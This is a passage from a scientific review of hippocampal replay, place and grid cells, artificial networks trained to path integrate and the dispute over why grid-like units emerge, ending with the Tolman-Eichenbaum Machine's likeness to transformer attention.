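When a rat stops to eat or falls asleep, theta gives way to irregular activity with short bursts, called sharp-wave ripples, in which many hippocampal cells fire together. In some bursts, place cells fire in the order the rat passed through their fields. This is called replay, and it is faster than a theta sequence. On a 10-metre track, Davidson and colleagues (2009) found that replay moved at about 8 metres per second. At that speed, cells A and B would fire about 12 milliseconds apart, one-twentieth of the gap during the run.

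Replay can also run backwards. Foster and Wilson reported in 2006 that when a rat pauses at the end of a track, its place cells often fire in reverse order (C, B, A in the example). In 2007 Diba and Buzsáki found forward replay mostly before a run and reverse replay mostly after it.

Most bursts do not match a known path. *Synchronized excitability in a network enables generation of internal neuronal sequences* analysed three rats that alternated between maze arms and ran in a wheel between trips. A median of 9% of the bursts closely matched the order of place fields in the maze arms, and about 10% matched the order of firing in the wheel. The hippocampus thus replays sequences it generated while landmarks stayed constant about as often as it replays routes.

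Replay appears to matter for memory. In 2012 Jadhav and colleagues used electrical pulses to cut ripples short in awake rats, and the rats became worse at a maze task that required them to remember which arm they had last visited. It is less clear whether replay keeps the next choice in memory during a wait. Yuan and colleagues found that bursts at the reward sites differed clearly between the left and right arms, but bursts during the wait did not.

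### Planning a route by landmarks

The evidence that hippocampal activity contributes to an animal's next choice depends on how the animal navigates. Gobbo and colleagues hid food in one of six sand-filled wells in an arena. Rats found the food and had to return to the same well 90 minutes later. Some rats started from different boxes around the arena and had to use landmarks outside it. Others started from the same box throughout a session and could learn a direction relative to their own body. When the researchers hid the outside landmarks with curtains, the first group's performance fell to near chance, while the second group's was unaffected.

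In the 10 seconds before a rat left its start box, some hippocampal cells with place fields at the wells fired, though the wells were up to 1.5 metres away. In landmark-trained rats, most of these cells had a field at a single well, while in the other rats many had fields covering two or more. Cells with fields at the correct well were more active before correct choices than before mistakes. The recordings used calcium imaging, which is too slow to show the cells' firing order, so they cannot show whether the rats replayed a route.

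Gobbo and colleagues then used light to silence CA1 while the rats were still in the start box. Only the landmark-trained rats chose less accurately. Silencing CA1 for the entire trial was not significantly worse, so the moments before departure seem to matter most. However, the light silenced cells for the rat's present location as well as those for its destination. Losing either signal could explain the deficit, because a landmark-trained rat, unlike one that always makes the same turn, has to work out which box it is in before it can plan a route.

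The result also concerns a brain that has just lost part of a working hippocampus. *Evidence of allocentric spatial learning in male rats with large lesions* reports that rats with lasting damage can still learn something from landmarks.

### Persistent firing in place cells

Some hippocampal cells fire throughout a wait, like those that Yuan and colleagues saw switch on after about five seconds. In a continuous attractor network, cells keep one another active through excitatory connections, but CA1 has few of these connections between its own cells. Saber Marouf, Reboreda and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic cellular persistent firing sustains hippocampal spatial representations during working memory*, tested whether individual cells can sustain their own firing.

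One study used a virus to reduce TRPC4, an ion channel, in the CA1 cells of mice. In brain slices, CA1 cells normally keep firing after a brief stimulus if a drug that mimics acetylcholine is present, and the treated cells largely lost this ability. In a T-shaped maze, the mice visited one arm, waited 30 seconds and then had to choose the other arm. Control mice chose correctly about 80% of the time and treated mice about 60%, with chance at 50%. Many control cells that were active early in the wait kept firing to its end, while most treated cells stopped within 7.5 seconds.

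The persistently firing cells were place cells with fields in the starting area, and their activity does not seem to store the remembered arm. After the first three seconds of the wait, a decoder could hardly ever recover the previous turn from this activity, even in control mice. The cells also fired just as strongly between trials, when the mouse was in the same place with nothing to remember.

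The firing therefore seems to maintain the signal for the current place while the animal stays there. In treated mice, a decoder located the animal well as it ran through the maze but made larger errors once the mouse stopped at the goal. Saber Marouf and colleagues suggest that a fading place signal there makes it harder to store which arm the mouse has visited. Control mice also had fewer strongly active cells at the first goal on trials that ended in a mistake, though this is only a correlation.

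Models that combine attractor connections with self-sustaining cells drift less than models with connections alone, so the combined models predict the gradual loss of position seen in treated mice. But the loss of TRPC4 lasted throughout the experiment, and Saber Marouf and colleagues could not rule out that this loss also disturbed phase precession or sharp-wave ripples.

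## Grid-like and place-like units in networks trained to navigate

Burak and Fiete chose the connections of their attractor network by hand so that it would form a grid. Researchers can also train an artificial network to keep track of its position and then look at how its units are tuned. If triangular lattices appear that nobody built in, the lattice may be a good solution to the task, and the brain may have arrived at it for the same reason. Grid-like units have appeared in such networks since 2018, but researchers still dispute how much of the result comes from the task and how much from their own design choices.

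### The standard experiment

A simulated animal wanders through a square box, often 2.2 metres wide, along a smooth random path. The network receives the starting position and then the animal's velocity **v** at every time step. Because the network is recurrent, its activity *h* at time *t* depends on its activity a moment earlier:

*h*(*t*) = *f*( *W h*(*t* − 1) + *B* **v**(*t*) ), output *y*(*t*) = *R h*(*t*)

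*W*, *B* and *R* are tables of connection strengths, which start as random numbers. The function *f* turns a unit's total input into its activity. Some researchers use tanh, which allows negative activity, and others use ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero. Training compares the output with the correct answer over many paths and adjusts all the connection strengths to reduce the error. Researchers don't present this procedure as an account of how young rats learn.

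After training, the researchers freeze the connections, send the simulated animal on a long walk, and compute a firing map and a gridness score for each unit, as they would for a rat's cells.

The training target may be the animal's *x* and *y* coordinates, or it may be the activity that idealised place cells would have at the animal's current position. In the second case, the network has many output units, each with its own preferred location. Both targets describe the same position, but the choice between them largely determines whether grid-like units appear.

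### The networks of 2018

In 2018, Cueva and Wei reported grid-like units in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, and Banino and colleagues reported them in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*.

| | Cueva and Wei | Banino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One layer of recurrent units | An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, followed by a layer without recurrent connections |
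| Target | *x* and *y* coordinates | Output units with one smooth bump each, like idealised place cells |
| Notable setting | Activity can be negative | Dropout, which silences a random half of the extra layer's units at each training step |
| What appeared | Grid-like units, often on a square lattice, and stripe-tuned units | Irregular, partly hexagonal maps in the extra layer |

Neither network matched the entorhinal cortex closely. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) compared the units of Banino and colleagues with blurred random noise. Blurring leaves blobs at roughly similar distances from each other, and some of the resulting patterns look hexagonal by chance. The units' grid scores were no higher than those of the noise. When a wall was removed and the simulated animal walked out, the units mostly froze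 at the values they had at the edge, whereas real grid cells keep firing in a regular pattern.

### Why some targets give grids

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, explained these differences by the form of the target, and the 2023 paper develops the argument in full. It concerns a single unit whose firing map is a list *g* of its activity at each position, scaled so that *g*ᵀ*g* = 1. The columns of a table *P* hold the maps that the output units should have. If the unit has the best possible connections to the outputs, the remaining error is

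‖*P* − *g g*ᵀ*P*‖² = constant − *g*ᵀ*C g*, with *C* = *PP*ᵀ

The entry *C*(*x*, *x*′) measures how similar the target activity is at positions *x* and *x*′. The best map *g* maximizes *g*ᵀ*Cg* and is the first principal component of the targets.

Now suppose that all the target bumps have the same shape and that their centres cover the floor evenly. The similarity of two positions then depends only on the displacement between them, so *C*(*x*, *x*′) = *S*(*x* − *x*′). Away from the walls, multiplying a wave by such a table returns the same wave, scaled by a number:

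Σₓ′ *S*(*x* − *x*′) cos(*kx*′) = *Ŝ*(*k*) cos(*kx*), where *Ŝ*(*k*) = Σ_d *S*(*d*) cos(*kd*)

The principal components are therefore waves. The step-matrix condition led to waves for much the same reason, since both treat every position alike. Each wave's strength is *Ŝ*(*k*), and the strongest wave is the first principal component.

A circular track with 12 spots is enough to show how the target picks the winner. Let a plain target unit have activity 2 at its own spot and 1 at each neighbouring spot. Let another kind of target also have an inhibited surround, with activity −1 at the spots two and three steps away. The strengths are:

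| Cycles round the track | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bump | 16 | 13.9 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bump with inhibited surround | 0 | 7.5 | 36 | 16 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

With plain bumps, the winning pattern has no cycles, so its activity is the same everywhere. The winning pattern has two cycles when a surround is added, so its peaks are six spots apart.

In two dimensions, a wave has a direction as well as a wavelength. Round targets are the same in every direction, so all waves of the best wavelength, and any mixture of them, work equally well. With wide targets the best wavelength is long, and the few such waves that fit in a square box run parallel to its walls. Adding them gives a square lattice like Cueva and Wei's. With narrow targets the best wavelength is short, so many waves fit, and their mixtures are irregular, like the maps of Banino and colleagues.

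Requiring activity to be non-negative breaks the tie in favour of maps with high peaks and shallow troughs. A single wave ranges from −1 to 1, and the sum of two waves at right angles ranges from −2 to 2. Three waves do better if the arrows for their directions have equal lengths and add up to zero. Their phases then also add up to zero, so where two waves are at their lowest, the third is at its highest, and the sum ranges from −1.5 to 3. The deepest trough is 1.41 standard deviations below zero for one wave, 2 for two and 1.22 for three.

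Three arrows of equal length add up to zero only if they point 120 degrees apart. Reversing an arrow leaves its stripes unchanged, so the three sets of stripes cross at 60 degrees, and their peaks coincide on a triangular lattice. A hexagonal pattern therefore needs both a favoured wavelength and non-negative activity.

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, and a feedforward network that receives place-like activity but no velocity. All three developed square grids when the place-like units had broad, plain bumps, and irregular maps when the bumps had surrounds. Adding a non-negativity constraint to the surrounds produced hexagonal grids in all three. Because the feedforward network has no velocity to integrate, its result shows that hexagonal grids do not require path integration.

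The recurrent network is still interesting as a path integrator. A mild penalty on large connection strengths allowed it to keep tracking position well outside the box it was trained in. Its stable activity patterns formed a torus, with the same four long-lasting features that Gardner and colleagues found in rats. Its individual connections looked disordered, but when Sorscher and colleagues arranged the units on a sheet by grid phase and averaged the connections over all units, nearby units excited one another and more distant ones inhibited one another. At the population level, training had produced a circuit much like those that modellers had built by hand.

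### The dispute over targets

The 2023 paper attributes its grids to training to path integrate "under simple biologically plausible constraints". Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete had already challenged this explanation of the earlier results in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, the function *f*, the training method and the target. They counted a network as a good path integrator if its position error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grids if even one unit scored above 0.8.

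Most of the networks learned to track position, but few had grid-like units. Training them to output coordinates or plain Gaussian bumps did not produce grids. Grids appeared when the target was a "difference of softmaxes", which subtracts a wide bump from a narrow one after scaling each so that its values across the output units add up to one. The earlier papers had described a plain difference of two Gaussians of equal amplitude, but their code used the softmax version. Schaeffer and colleagues found no grids with the equal-amplitude target.

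They also varied the amplitudes of the two Gaussians within the range where the wave theory allows grids. Of 1,086 runs, one scored at least as well as the softmax networks. Two more runs with the same settings as that one but different random starting values scored poorly.

Unlike the real system, almost every successful network had only one grid module. The width the researchers chose for the target bumps set the grid's spacing, so the spacing was not a prediction. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target units several fields of different sizes, as many real place cells have, the networks still tracked position accurately, but the grids disappeared.

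The count of 11,000 is weak evidence of how probable grids are in general, because it depends on which settings one samples. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings near those that had already worked, which should have made grids more common than in a wider search.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that grids "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should". This is a fair answer for coordinate and plain-bump targets, because the theory requires a favoured wavelength and these targets have none. It is a weaker answer to the 1,086 runs, most of which produced no grids where the theory allowed them.

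Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, noted that the reply had tested target widths only between 11 and 13 centimetres, while their own sweep ran from 8 to 20. The networks in the reply had 4,096 units and theirs had 1,024, so they repeated the sweep with 4,096 and again found that grids depended sharply on the width. They also examined new code from Sorscher's group that produced square lattices from plain Gaussian targets. The code used a more elaborate LSTM with 50% dropout, and when they reduced the dropout, the lattices vanished, though the network still tracked position. Their ReLU networks developed both hexagonal and square lattices, although the theory predicts hexagonal ones.

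The theory can survive its sensitivity to settings, since evolution could have found the right ones. The larger problem is whether its targets match real place cells. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* used recordings of place cells to test two assumptions: that the similarity of the population's activity depends only on displacement, and that each cell has an inhibited surround. Neither seemed likely to hold. Place fields also cluster around goals, which violates the derivation's assumption of even coverage. The wave argument is mathematically sound, and inhibition in hand-built attractor networks selects a wavelength in a similar way, but the argument is poorly supported as an account of how place cells would give rise to grids.

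The two groups also disagree about how to interpret a network's ability to predict neural recordings. The 2023 theory paper reports that trained networks fit entorhinal activity significantly better than hand-designed models. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that much of this advantage comes from the variety of the networks' firing maps. They measured variety with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one independent direction of the activity. Two directions with equal variance give 2, and variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2. Architectures with a higher ratio had higher published prediction scores, as expected if the regression just had more patterns to combine. Schaeffer and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, but other groups found a similar relation for vision in macaques and hearing in humans.

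Lattices can also form when the training targets lack inhibited surrounds. Xu and colleagues, cited by Schaeffer and colleagues, obtained them from Gaussian targets by also requiring that distances between activity patterns match distances on the floor. Without that requirement, the lattices did not form. Networks can also learn to path integrate without forming grids. Pettersen and colleagues' network does so, and they conclude that other spatial cells may be able to support path integration.

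### Stripe-tuned units as the integrators

In networks that do develop grids, the grid-like units may not be the ones that add up movement. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, found that stripe-tuned units do this instead. These units, often called band cells, have firing maps made of parallel bands. They sorted a trained network's units by their firing maps, removed connections between the groups to trace the flow of information, and analysed each group as an attractor network. They argue that stripe-tuned and grid-like units form a hierarchy, contrary to the usual view that grid cells are the principal integrator of velocity.

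Each group of stripe-tuned units works like the ring of twelve cells. Its bump moves with the distance the animal has gone in one direction and is unaffected by movement at right angles. Two such groups with different directions are enough to track movement on a floor. If the target favours one wavelength, adding three sets of stripes 60 degrees apart produces the grid-like units, as with the three waves earlier.

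Splitting the problem this way requires fewer units. A sheet of 225 units has only 15 along each side, while two rings that share the same 225 can have about 112 each, so their bumps can move in much finer steps. *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer* (2026) compared attractor circuits of equal size. At every size, the circuit with only stripe-tuned units made substantially smaller position errors than the circuit with only grid-like units, and it was accurate even at the smallest size, 225 units. The paper concludes that grids represent space and that the integration happens elsewhere.

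That conclusion is hard to apply to rats. The displaced connections that Vollan and colleagues inferred suggest that a grid module shifts its own bump of activity, but no one has yet reported a trained network that moves its activity through conjunctive grid units. Rats may also have less need for a solution that uses few cells, because a grid module has thousands. The brain and these networks probably solve the same problem in different ways, and we don't yet know why training tends to produce stripes.

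### Grid-like and place-like units from predicting the senses

In all the networks described so far, the experimenter supplies information that an animal has to work out for itself, such as its correct position or its velocity in room coordinates. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a network only to predict its next sensory observation.

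The observations are lists of numbers that vary smoothly across a box 220 centimetres wide, so nearby places produce similar lists. At each step the network receives the current list with some entries hidden, together with the animal's speed and how far it has just turned. Half of the network's 2,048 units receive this input, and the others are connected only to other units in the network. The network follows Dale's law, meaning each unit's outgoing connections are either all excitatory or all inhibitory. Wang and colleagues made 80% of the units excitatory, about the proportion in the cortex.

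After training, the network had 307 place-like units and 58 grid-like ones. The place-like units appeared in both halves of the network, while most grid-like units were in the half without direct input. Ten repeats with different random starting values produced an average of 299 place-like units (standard deviation 5) and 30 grid-like units (standard deviation 19). The grid count also depends heavily on the threshold. The 58 units in the main network had grid scores above 0.3. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the count to 542, and many of those 542 had lattices distorted near the walls.

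Wang and colleagues then trained 1,000 networks, covering every combination of ten noise levels, ten amounts of hidden input and ten rates of activity decay. They describe the two kinds of unit as coexisting robustly across these settings. Place-like units did appear under nearly all of them, but periodic maps appeared mainly when the noise was high and failed to form when too much of the input was hidden. This sweep used the looser threshold of 0.1, so it is better evidence that periodic firing is common in such networks than that clean triangular lattices are.

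Their explanation divides prediction into two tasks. First, hidden entries push the network's activity away from the patterns that real places produce, and the network has to restore the correct pattern. Units tied to a single location suit this task, because settling on the pattern for the wrong place would give the wrong prediction. Second, the network has to move from the pattern for one place to the pattern for the next. A repeating code suits this task because it shifts in the same way everywhere.

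Changes to the network show which ingredients matter:

- Without Dale's law, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3.
- With an adjustable constant input to each unit, which can keep activity low without inhibition, no unit passed as grid-like, though place-like units remained.
- Without any motion signal, both kinds of unit still formed, because successive observations already reveal how the animal has moved.

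The importance of inhibition fits the older attractor models, in which inhibition produces the pattern. It also makes the network less surprising than it first appears, since the researchers built in a kind of circuit that tends to form lattices. But they avoided the main objection to the earlier work, which was that it specified a target with a favoured wavelength.

The network also reproduces several results from neural recordings without further changes to its design. Place-like units form earlier in training than grid-like ones, as they do in young rodents. In a maze of narrow corridors the lattices break into fragments, and in a three-dimensional volume the fields have local order but no overall lattice, as in flying bats. When a wall between two rooms is removed, the separate lattices merge into one, while the place-like units keep their fields. This differs from the model of Pettersen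 and colleagues, whose place-like units remapped completely when a central wall was added. Recording place cells before and after such a change could help decide between the two models, although Pettersen and colleagues gave their network information about which room it was in, and Wang and colleagues did not.

The model has only one module, with an average spacing of 26 centimetres. It therefore doesn't explain why a rat has several.

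### Networks that never learned to navigate

Luo, Mok and Love questioned whether a resemblance to place cells means much. They built a virtual laboratory and placed a simulated agent at each point of a 17 by 17 grid, where it took 24 pictures, 15 degrees apart. They fed the pictures to networks designed to recognise objects in photographs, including two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer. None had been trained to navigate, and none combined successive pictures.

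Luo, Mok and Love then fitted linear probes to the networks' activity for 30% of the points and tested them on the others. The probes recovered the agent's position, its heading and its distance from the nearest wall with errors far below chance. They also did so in untrained networks with random connections.

Many units in these networks met the usual criteria for place, head-direction or boundary cells, and many met more than one. To test whether these units mattered, Luo, Mok and Love removed the most place-like, direction-tuned or boundary-tuned units and fitted the probes again. The errors hardly changed, even when they removed a large share, and removing the same number of units at random had about the same effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the probes raised the errors more, but the remaining units still held much of the information. They conclude that such cells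 are an inevitable by-product of complex systems and have no special role in spatial cognition, and they would like neuroscientists to stop cataloguing cell types.

Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported grid-like behaviour in feedforward networks trained on non-spatial tasks. They concluded that grid coding is an effective representation for both brains and artificial networks. This result also calls for caution, because smooth maps such as blurred noise can get respectable grid scores by chance.

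The results on place-like units show that a firing map alone is weak evidence for a cell's function. Neighbouring points in the virtual room give similar images, so the input already contains information about position, and even a random network preserves much of it. A unit that responds to some feature of the view will therefore often respond in one part of the room. The results are less persuasive as evidence that place cells are unnecessary, because real place and grid cells are harder to explain this way. Grid cells keep their patterns of joint activity in darkness and during sleep, when there is no view to supply the position.

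The removal test also shows less than its interpretation suggests. Because the researchers fitted a new probe after each removal, it shows only that the remaining units carry the same information. A large population of place cells would also pass, because their fields overlap. Finding out whether a system depends on particular cells requires testing its behaviour, and the image networks have no behaviour that uses position. In mice, which do use position to navigate, path integration got worse when Gil and colleagues disrupted the grid cells.

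## A model of hippocampal memory and its likeness to the transformer

The hippocampus supports memory for nonspatial relations, such as who ranks above whom, as well as for space. Some neuroscientists think that it and the entorhinal cortex use one kind of code for both. This idea led to a model of hippocampal memory whose equations turned out to be very close to those of transformer attention.

### Bird shapes and sound frequencies

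In 2016 Constantinescu and colleagues tested the idea with a "bird space", whose two dimensions were the lengths of a bird's neck and legs. Each shape is a point in this space. A bird whose neck and legs change steadily moves along a straight line, and the ratio of the two changes sets the direction. Volunteers first learned which shapes went with which Christmas symbols. In the brain scanner, according to *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, they watched a bird change shape for one second, imagined the change continuing in the same way for four more, and then chose the symbol they would have reached.

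The study used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The researchers looked for a signal that follows cos 6(θ − φ), where θ is the direction of movement through the space and φ is the orientation of the supposed grid. If φ is 10 degrees, the signal peaks when θ is 10, 70, 130, 190, 250 or 310 degrees. They found the signal in much the same regions that show it when people move through a virtual room, and it was consistent between sessions more than a week apart.

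Other groups have since found sixfold signals in other abstract spaces. Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, used a space whose axes were how pleasant and how intense an emotion is. The signal appeared in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, both when people watched changing faces and when they read sequences of phrases.

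Aronov, Nevers and Tank (2017), in *Mapping of a non-spatial dimension by the hippocampal/entorhinal circuit*, recorded single cells in rats trained to hold down a joystick while a tone rose from 2 kilohertz, and to let go when it was between 15 and 22 kilohertz. The tone rose at a different speed on each trial, so the rats could not rely on timing. They let go in the target range on about 71% of trials.

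Of 2,208 cells in the hippocampus, 40% changed their firing rate during the task, as did 51% of 1,164 cells in the medial entorhinal cortex. Many of these cells fired around the time of the press or the release. *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* reports that 5.5% of the hippocampal cells and 9.4% of the entorhinal cells fired at a particular sound frequency. These cells had "frequency fields", much as place cells have place fields.

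The cells' responses depended on the task, not only on the tone. When rats heard the same sounds without doing the task, 1.7% of hippocampal cells responded, compared with 31% of the same cells during the task. When a reward followed each of these passive sounds, about 20% responded, although with wider fields.

Some place cells and grid cells took part, but they were less likely to do so than their neighbours. The task engaged 34% of 105 grid cells and 47% of the other entorhinal cells. Aronov and colleagues could not test whether the grid cells formed a lattice over the frequencies, because most had between zero and three fields in the task. Pitch may also be less abstract than it seems. *Brain Bases for Navigating Acoustic Features* points out that people implicitly associate higher tones with higher points in space, so the overlap with spatial cells could arise from that association.

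### What a sixfold signal says about grid cells

An fMRI scanner divides the brain into small cubes, often 3 millimetres on a side, and records one number for all the neurons in each. A human grid module probably extends over 4 to 5 millimetres, so a cube in the entorhinal cortex would contain part of one module or parts of two. The lattices in a module are shifted evenly over all phases. The cells' total activity should therefore be about the same in every direction of movement, so any dependence on direction has to come from something else.

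Bin Khalid, Reifenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations*, simulated 1,024 grid cells to compare three candidates:

- Conjunctive cells may prefer directions that line up with the axes of the lattice, so that the population fires more when a person moves along an axis.
- Cells may tire. A path along an axis crosses the fields of a few cells again and again, while other paths cross the fields of many cells less often, so tiring would lower the total more along the axes.
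- Neighbouring cells may have similar phases, in which case a cube would behave somewhat like one big grid cell.

Conjunctive cells produced a sixfold signal for every kind of path if their tuning was narrow and their preferred directions lay within a few degrees of the grid axes. Researchers have not established either condition in humans, and one analysis of rat recordings found preferred directions with a tenfold symmetry, which would produce no sixfold signal. Tiring of the cells produced the signal only for long straight paths. Similar phases produced it only when every path started from the same point, and the clustering found in experiments is probably too weak.

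The signal may also come from cells other than grid cells. Bin Khalid and colleagues note that head-direction cells would produce it too if their preferred directions happened to lie 60 degrees apart. This could explain why it appears in frontal and parietal regions, where rodent studies have found hardly any grid cells. Some studies have not found the signal. An EEG study found no sixfold signal while people moved through a space of vowel sounds, and an fMRI study of choices between valued options found none in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

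Constantinescu and colleagues wrote that "the coarse nature of the fMRI signal urges caution" about neuronal codes, as quoted in Nautilus' *New Evidence for the Strange Geometry of Thought* (2019). A sixfold signal in bird space is therefore evidence only that some direction-dependent process with the same symmetry is at work when people think about shapes. Grid cells are a good candidate for that process, but only recordings of single cells could identify them.

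It is also unclear whether people use whatever produces the signal. Ma and Kragel found that the grid-like signal did not depend on what people did, but a separate signal for distance predicted their judgements of emotion. In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* (2025), people applied what they had learned to a rotated version of a task before the sixfold signal in their parietal cortex had adjusted. *Spatially periodic computation in the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit during navigation* (2026) reports a closer link between signal and behaviour. People changing the shape of objects performed better in some directions than in others, in a threefold pattern that matched a threefold signal in the hippocampus.

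### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

These experiments don't explain how a code for space could help with anything else. Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020) proposed an answer in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, a neural network usually called TEM. It is named after Tolman and after Howard Eichenbaum, who studied the hippocampus's role in memory for relations.

TEM moves between the places of an environment and finds an arbitrary object at each. It receives the object and the action that brought it there, such as "north", and has to predict the next object. Nobody shows it the layout. Different environments have the same layout rules but different objects, so TEM can do well in a new one only by keeping the rules separate from the objects. For this it uses three codes:

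- The structural code *g* represents where TEM is in the layout, whatever the objects are. It corresponds to the medial entorhinal cortex, where the grid cells are.
- The sensory code *x* represents the object. It corresponds to the lateral entorhinal cortex.
- The conjunctive code *p* combines the two, so a unit in it is active only for a certain object at certain places. It corresponds to the hippocampus.

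Each action *a* has its own table of connections *W*ₐ, which changes the structural code:

*g*ₜ₊₁ = σ(*g*ₜ*W*ₐ)

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function. This is path integration, and the same table applies wherever TEM is, as in the step condition that Dorrell and Whittington use to explain grid cells. TEM has to learn tables that give each place its own code, or memories of different places would mix. The tables must also make every route to a place lead to the same code, or TEM would not find the memory again.

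### A room with four places

In a room with four places arranged two by two, a code that meets both demands needs only four units, one each for west, east, south and north. TEM starts in the southwest corner, where there is a lamp. It moves north to a chair, east to a plant and south to a clock.

| Place | Object | Structural code (west, east, south, north) |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest | Lamp | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
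| Northwest | Chair | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Northeast | Plant | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Southeast | Clock | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

The table for "north" moves activity from the south unit to the north unit and leaves the west and east units unchanged, so it works in either column. The tables for the other three actions work the same way.

The conjunctive code has 16 units, one for each pair of a structural unit and an object. At the lamp, the units "west and lamp" and "south and lamp" are active. TEM then stores the memory in a single step by strengthening the connections between units that are active together, a rule called Hebbian learning.

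TEM now goes west from the clock and has to predict what it will find. The action changes the structural code from (0, 1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1, 0), the code it had at the start. This code excites every conjunctive unit that involves west or south. The lamp's memory has two such units, the chair's and the clock's have one each, and the plant's has none, so TEM predicts the lamp, although it has never gone from the clock to the lamp.

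In a second room with the same layout and four new objects, TEM keeps its action tables and resets only its Hebbian connections. After three steps it has seen all four objects and can predict the result of all eight possible moves. A learner that memorized each move separately would have to make all eight first. This advantage grows with the size of the environment. In an example from Whittington and colleagues, 18 steps are enough to infer 42 links. When they tested TEM after training, its accuracy rose with the share of places it had visited rather than the share of links it had used.

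This is possible because the model learns at two speeds. Backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's connections to reduce its errors, changes the action tables slowly over many environments. The Hebbian connections change at every step and store information about only the current environment.

TEM corrects its drift much as walls correct the drift of grid cells. It uses the current object to retrieve the structural codes it had when that object last appeared, then adjusts its current code towards them.

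### Families, laps and remapping

The actions in TEM need not be movements. In a family tree, the places are people and the actions are relations such as "mother" and "brother". After training on many families, TEM was given two facts about a new family, that Bob is Cat's brother and that Cat is Fran's mother, and it inferred that Fran is Bob's niece. Given a ranking of five items, it could also identify the one three above the lowest.

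A family tree is harder to represent than a floor because the order of the steps matters. Going north and then east leads to the same place as going east and then north. Father followed by brother leads to an uncle, while brother followed by father leads back to one's own father. Moves of a bump on a grid module's torus always give the same result in either order, so a grid module alone cannot represent a family tree. TEM can, because its action tables are not limited to moves of this kind.

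In two-dimensional layouts, many of TEM's structural units developed grid-like firing maps with several spacings, and others developed banded maps. The grid-like maps appeared both when each place had four neighbours and when each had six, although a sixfold pattern is less surprising when the layout itself is sixfold. When TEM's simulated animal preferred to stay near walls or approach objects, some structural units came to resemble boundary cells or cells that fire at a set distance and direction from any object.

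The conjunctive units resembled place cells and remapped between environments. In TEM this remapping is only partly random, because a conjunctive unit can move only to places where its structural input is also active. Whittington and colleagues looked for the same constraint in earlier recordings of place and grid cells from seven rats and four mice. For each pair of cells, they measured how strongly the grid cell fired at the place cell's peak in one environment and in another. The two values correlated at 0.32 in the rats (115 pairs) and 0.27 in the mice (64 pairs), compared with 0.31 in TEM. Shuffled data rarely gave values as high. The result supports a link between place cells and grid cells, but it hardly favours TEM over simpler models in which place cells sum grid input, because those also predict a link.

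A task with laps better tests TEM's wider claim. Sun and colleagues had mice run round a track and rewarded them on every fourth lap. Some hippocampal cells fired at one spot on every lap, while others fired at one spot mainly on a particular lap of each four, such as the second. TEM developed both kinds when trained on a similar task. When the surroundings changed, its lap-tuned units fired at new spots but kept their preferred lap, as the mouse cells did. TEM also predicts that some entorhinal cells follow the four-lap cycle, but Sun and colleagues did not record entorhinal cells.

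### Reading the memory by attention

Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, showed that TEM's memory performs nearly the same computation as an attention head. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token, then weights each earlier token's value by how well that token's key matches the current token's query.

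The derivation starts from the Hebbian memory. Let *s* number the stored moments. The conjunctive code at moment *s* contains every product of one entry of *g*ₛ and one entry of *x*ₛ. Hebbian learning adds up *p*ₛᵀ*p*ₛ for all stored moments to form the connections *M*. If a query *q* enters the memory, the result after one step, ignoring nonlinearity, is

*qM* = Σₛ (*q* · *p*ₛ) *p*ₛ

Each stored moment comes back in proportion to its match with the query. To ask "what is here?", TEM lets the current structural code *g*ₜ excite all the units it belongs to, whatever the object. The match then splits into two factors:

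*q* · *p*ₛ = (*g*ₜ · *g*ₛ) × (sum of the entries of *x*ₛ)

To get a prediction, TEM reduces the retrieved conjunctive code to its sensory part by adding up all the units that share an object. This gives

*x̂* = Σₛ *c*ₛ (*g*ₜ · *g*ₛ) *x*ₛ

where *c*ₛ is the sum of the entries of *g*ₛ times the sum of the entries of *x*ₛ. In the room with four places, *c*ₛ is 2 for every memory. Whittington, Warren and Behrens expect a trained TEM to keep it roughly constant too, because otherwise some memories would come back more strongly than others wherever TEM was.

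The conjunctive code and the connections *M* have now disappeared from the formula. What remains is attention, with these parts:

| In an attention head | In TEM | In the room, after the step west |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Current structural code *g*ₜ | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Keys | Structural codes of earlier moments | The codes of the four corners |
| Values | Sensory codes of earlier moments | Lamp, chair, plant, clock |
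| Positional encoding | The structural code, which actions update | West, east, south and north units |

The remaining difference is the weighting. TEM uses the match *g*ₜ · *g*ₛ directly, while a transformer passes it through a softmax, which turns the matches into positive weights that add up to one:

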